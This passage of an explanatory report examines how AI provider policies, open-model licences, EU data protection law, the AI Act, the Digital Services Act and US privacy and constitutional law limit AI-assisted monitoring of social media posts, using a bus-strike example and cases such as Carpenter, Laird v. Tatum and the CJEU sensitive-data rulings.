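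Sticking to such a ban can hurt a provider. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* describes complaints from law enforcement agencies that Anthropic's policy was holding them back. In 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November that a federal appeals court had upheld the designation, although a court in California had found a parallel one unconstitutional.

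OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, which also rules out mass domestic surveillance. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the company criticised other AI developers for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work and said its own approach protected better against misuse. TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians* reports that OpenAI's earlier ban on military use did not stop the Pentagon from accessing its models through Microsoft's Azure service, where different policies applied.

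### Account bans and downloadable models

A provider that discovers misuse can close the operator's account, as OpenAI did with the accounts of people working on the Chinese listening tools. This interrupts the work, but the operator keeps all the posts it has collected and can take them to another provider.

Providers also see only part of what an operator does. Suppose the contractor sends the 140 picket posts to a model one at a time, without account names, and asks whether each supports the strike. The university might send the same requests. The contractor can then match the answers to the accounts on its own computer, where the provider can't see.

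Developers of downloadable models lack even this limited control. They publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model without contacting the developer. The developer can't see the posts, close an account or take back the file. Meta's licence for Llama forbids users to infer sensitive information about people without the rights and consents that the law requires, but Meta has no way of knowing when someone breaks this rule. Other downloadable models have licences without such limits, and if a model refuses a task, an operator can retrain it to comply.

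Small downloadable models already sort posts adequately, but the strongest models may be better at working out who someone is. Provider policies are therefore more likely to hinder a contractor who wants to identify people than one who wants a list of accounts that post criticism.

### European data protection law

Privacy law applies whichever model an operator uses. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, even if that person made it public. An operator needs a legal ground for holding posts, such as consent, a public task, or a legitimate interest that the posters' interests do not override. It must normally tell people that it has their data and delete what it no longer needs. National regulators enforce these rules and can fine an operator up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

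The GDPR gives extra protection to sensitive information, including data about a person's health, political opinions, religion, sexual orientation and trade union membership. In August 2022, the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-184/20 that this protection also covers traits that can be inferred from other data. Lithuania required the head of a publicly funded organisation to declare private interests, and an ethics commission published such declarations online. A declaration naming a spouse or partner can reveal a person's sexual orientation, so the court treated publishing it as processing sensitive data. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the court added that the protection applies whether or not the information is correct and whether or not the company was trying to learn it.

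If the strike monitor labels someone as a union member, the label is probably sensitive data even if the model got it wrong. The ruling may also make almost any long posting history sensitive, because GPT-4o could often guess people's party from posts on other subjects. On a narrower reading, posts become sensitive only when an operator infers a sensitive trait from them or makes it easy for others to do so. The university could then count posts by topic fairly freely but would need a special justification to label authors. According to a leaked draft, the European Commission considered limiting the extra protection to data that directly reveals a trait, but it left this out of the reforms it proposed in November 2025.

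An operator may use sensitive information that people have "manifestly made public" themselves, as a driver does by posting "I'm the union rep". This exception is narrower than it sounds. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had spoken publicly about being gay, but in 2024 the court held that this did not entitle Facebook to choose advertisements for him using other data about his sexual orientation, obtained elsewhere. A contractor who inferred someone's union membership from posts about shifts and meetings would struggle to rely on the exception.

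The same posts put different operators in very different positions:

| Operator | Position under EU law |
|---|---|
| University team | May reuse posts for research and skip notifying 9,000 people if that would take disproportionate effort. Needs safeguards, and a basis in EU or national law or another exception for sensitive traits |
| Bus company's contractor | Needs a legitimate interest, and has no obvious exception for inferring union membership |
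| Police | Follow a separate directive. May process sensitive data when strictly necessary, including data that people manifestly made public |
| Intelligence agency | Mostly outside EU law when it acts for national security |

The contractor has the weakest legal case but a good chance of going unnoticed, because regulators rely heavily on complaints and people can't complain about a file they don't know exists. Operators outside Europe are even harder to restrain. Clearview AI, a US company, scraped billions of photographs from the web to build a face search engine. Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. The Dutch regulator fined it another €30.5 million in 2024, noting that the earlier fines had not changed the company's behaviour.

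### The AI Act and researcher access

The EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025, but most of the bans are a poor match for tools that monitor online discussion. One forbids using only profiling or personality traits to predict that a person will commit a crime. Police who acted only on a score like the one Lane and colleagues designed might break this rule, though they may use software to support a human assessment already based on facts linked to a crime.

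Two other bans in the AI Act cover only AI that uses biometric data, such as faces and voices. One stops employers from inferring workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and the other stops anyone from sorting people by political opinion or union membership. A bus company that used cameras to find angry drivers would therefore break the Act, but if it looked for anger in their posts, the GDPR would apply instead.

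The act also exempts national security and systems built solely for scientific research. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the act's separate requirements for high-risk systems, which include many police tools, but did not propose loosening these bans.

Article 40 of another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give approved researchers data for studying "systemic risks", such as threats to elections or public health. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, request only the data they need, show that they can keep it secure and confidential, and publish their results free of charge. National authorities approve the applications. Under rules that took effect in October 2025, they can make researchers work inside a secure system instead of downloading the data.

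A separate part of Article 40 covers access to public posts and sets lighter conditions. Under either route, X allows researchers to use the data only to study systemic risks in the EU and generally forbids them to share it with anyone outside their approved application. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

This system has an advantage over most safeguards because someone checks the operator before it receives any posts. However, a bus strike is probably too local to count as a systemic risk. The contractor could never qualify, but doesn't need to apply to scrape.

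### What US law restrains

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, so a private company can usually collect and analyse public posts. Strikers may get more help from labour law, which bars employers from spying on union activity. But employers can watch what workers do openly, and the federal law does not cover public employees, including many bus drivers.

Congress passed the Privacy Act in 1974, after learning that the Army and the FBI had kept files on protesters. The Act bars federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, such as speech and protest, unless the people concerned consent, a statute expressly authorises it, or the record is "pertinent to and within the scope of an authorized law enforcement activity".

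That last exception is very broad. ICE can argue that critical posts help it judge which critics might become violent, and a court would have to decide whether a given post is pertinent to that judgment. The act also protects only citizens and lawful permanent residents, which leaves out many people ICE deals with.

People have sometimes won under the act. In 2004, the FBI wrote a memo about Antiwar.com, a news and opinion site, and its managing editor, Eric Garris. Garris learned of the memo in 2011 and sued. In 2019, a federal appeals court ruled that the FBI may not keep a record of protected speech unless it is pertinent to an ongoing authorised activity, and ordered the bureau to expunge the memo. A monitor that stores everything in case it becomes useful later would be hard to defend under this ruling. But someone has to discover a record before they can sue over it, and the order in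 Garris's case came 15 years after the FBI wrote the memo.

DHS also adopted its own rules. A 2012 directive required DHS offices to get approval from the department's privacy office before using social media to collect personal information for operations. In 2019, acting secretary Kevin McAleenan instructed staff not to collect or use information about protected speech, with exceptions much like those in the Privacy Act. Internal rules can require officials to document what they are doing, and the public learned some details of ICE's monitoring from such records. But a later secretary can change the rules without Congress, and outsiders usually can't enforce them in court.

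### Is reading public posts a search?

The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches, but the government maintains that reading public posts is not a search. The Supreme Court held in 1967 that the amendment does not protect what a person knowingly exposes to the public. On this view, an officer who may read a poster on a wall without a warrant should not need one to read the same words on X, and software only lets the officer read them faster.

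The usual reply is that reading posts on a large enough scale is a different activity from reading a few. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that police had conducted a search when they obtained 127 days of a man's phone location records without a warrant, even though he had been visible to others on many of his journeys. In 2021, a federal appeals court applied similar reasoning to aircraft that photographed most of Baltimore in daylight, because police could piece together individuals' movements from the stored images.

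SiliconANGLE (2025) makes a similar argument about language models. A keyword search returns only what an officer thought to look for, whereas a model can answer open-ended questions about what people intend or whom they oppose. This gives police a reason to examine everyone and then pick suspects, although they are supposed to have grounds for suspicion first.

The comparison with location records is imperfect because Carpenter's phone recorded his movements without his doing anything, while author 0417 chose to post about the depot gate. Courts have generally not treated reading posts as a search, no matter how many the government reads. The argument about scale is more persuasive for facts that people did not choose to publish, such as a home address or real name that a model works out from hundreds of posts. Even then, the government can answer that detectives have always drawn conclusions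 from public facts.

### Lawsuits and bills

Critics of government monitoring therefore often rely on the First Amendment instead, but they must first show that the monitoring harmed them. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), people challenged the Army's monitoring of lawful protests because it discouraged them from speaking. The Supreme Court dismissed the case by five votes to four, holding that the mere existence of the programme was not a sufficient injury. This makes it difficult for people to sue if the only harm is that they stopped posting. David Streever, the ICE critic whom agents tracked to a hotel, can point to a much more concrete injury in his lawsuit.

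Three labour unions are testing the limits of that rule. In October 2025, the United Auto Workers, the Communications Workers of America and the American Federation of Teachers sued the State Department and DHS. They allege that the government uses AI and other automated tools to search noncitizens' posts for opinions it dislikes, then uses the immigration system to punish some of the people who express them. The unions say that, as a result, members have deleted posts and avoided union activity online, which makes organising harder. If a court accepts this as an injury, people could challenge a monitoring programme before agents visit them.

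Congress could settle some of these questions by statute. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop police and intelligence agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The House of Representatives passed it in April 2024, but the Senate did not. The House version still let agencies buy information that people had voluntarily made public, provided the seller had complied with the law and with the website's terms of service. It could therefore have given a platform's terms some of the force of law, by barring agencies from buying posts that a vendor had scraped in breach of those terms.

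The bill would not have applied to posts that an agency collected itself. In 2025, a group of senators introduced the Privacy Act Modernization Act, which would cover more kinds of government records and strengthen the penalties for misusing them. If Congress also narrowed the exception for law enforcement, this act would do more than a limit on purchases to protect people whose posts an agency had stored in a table of authors.
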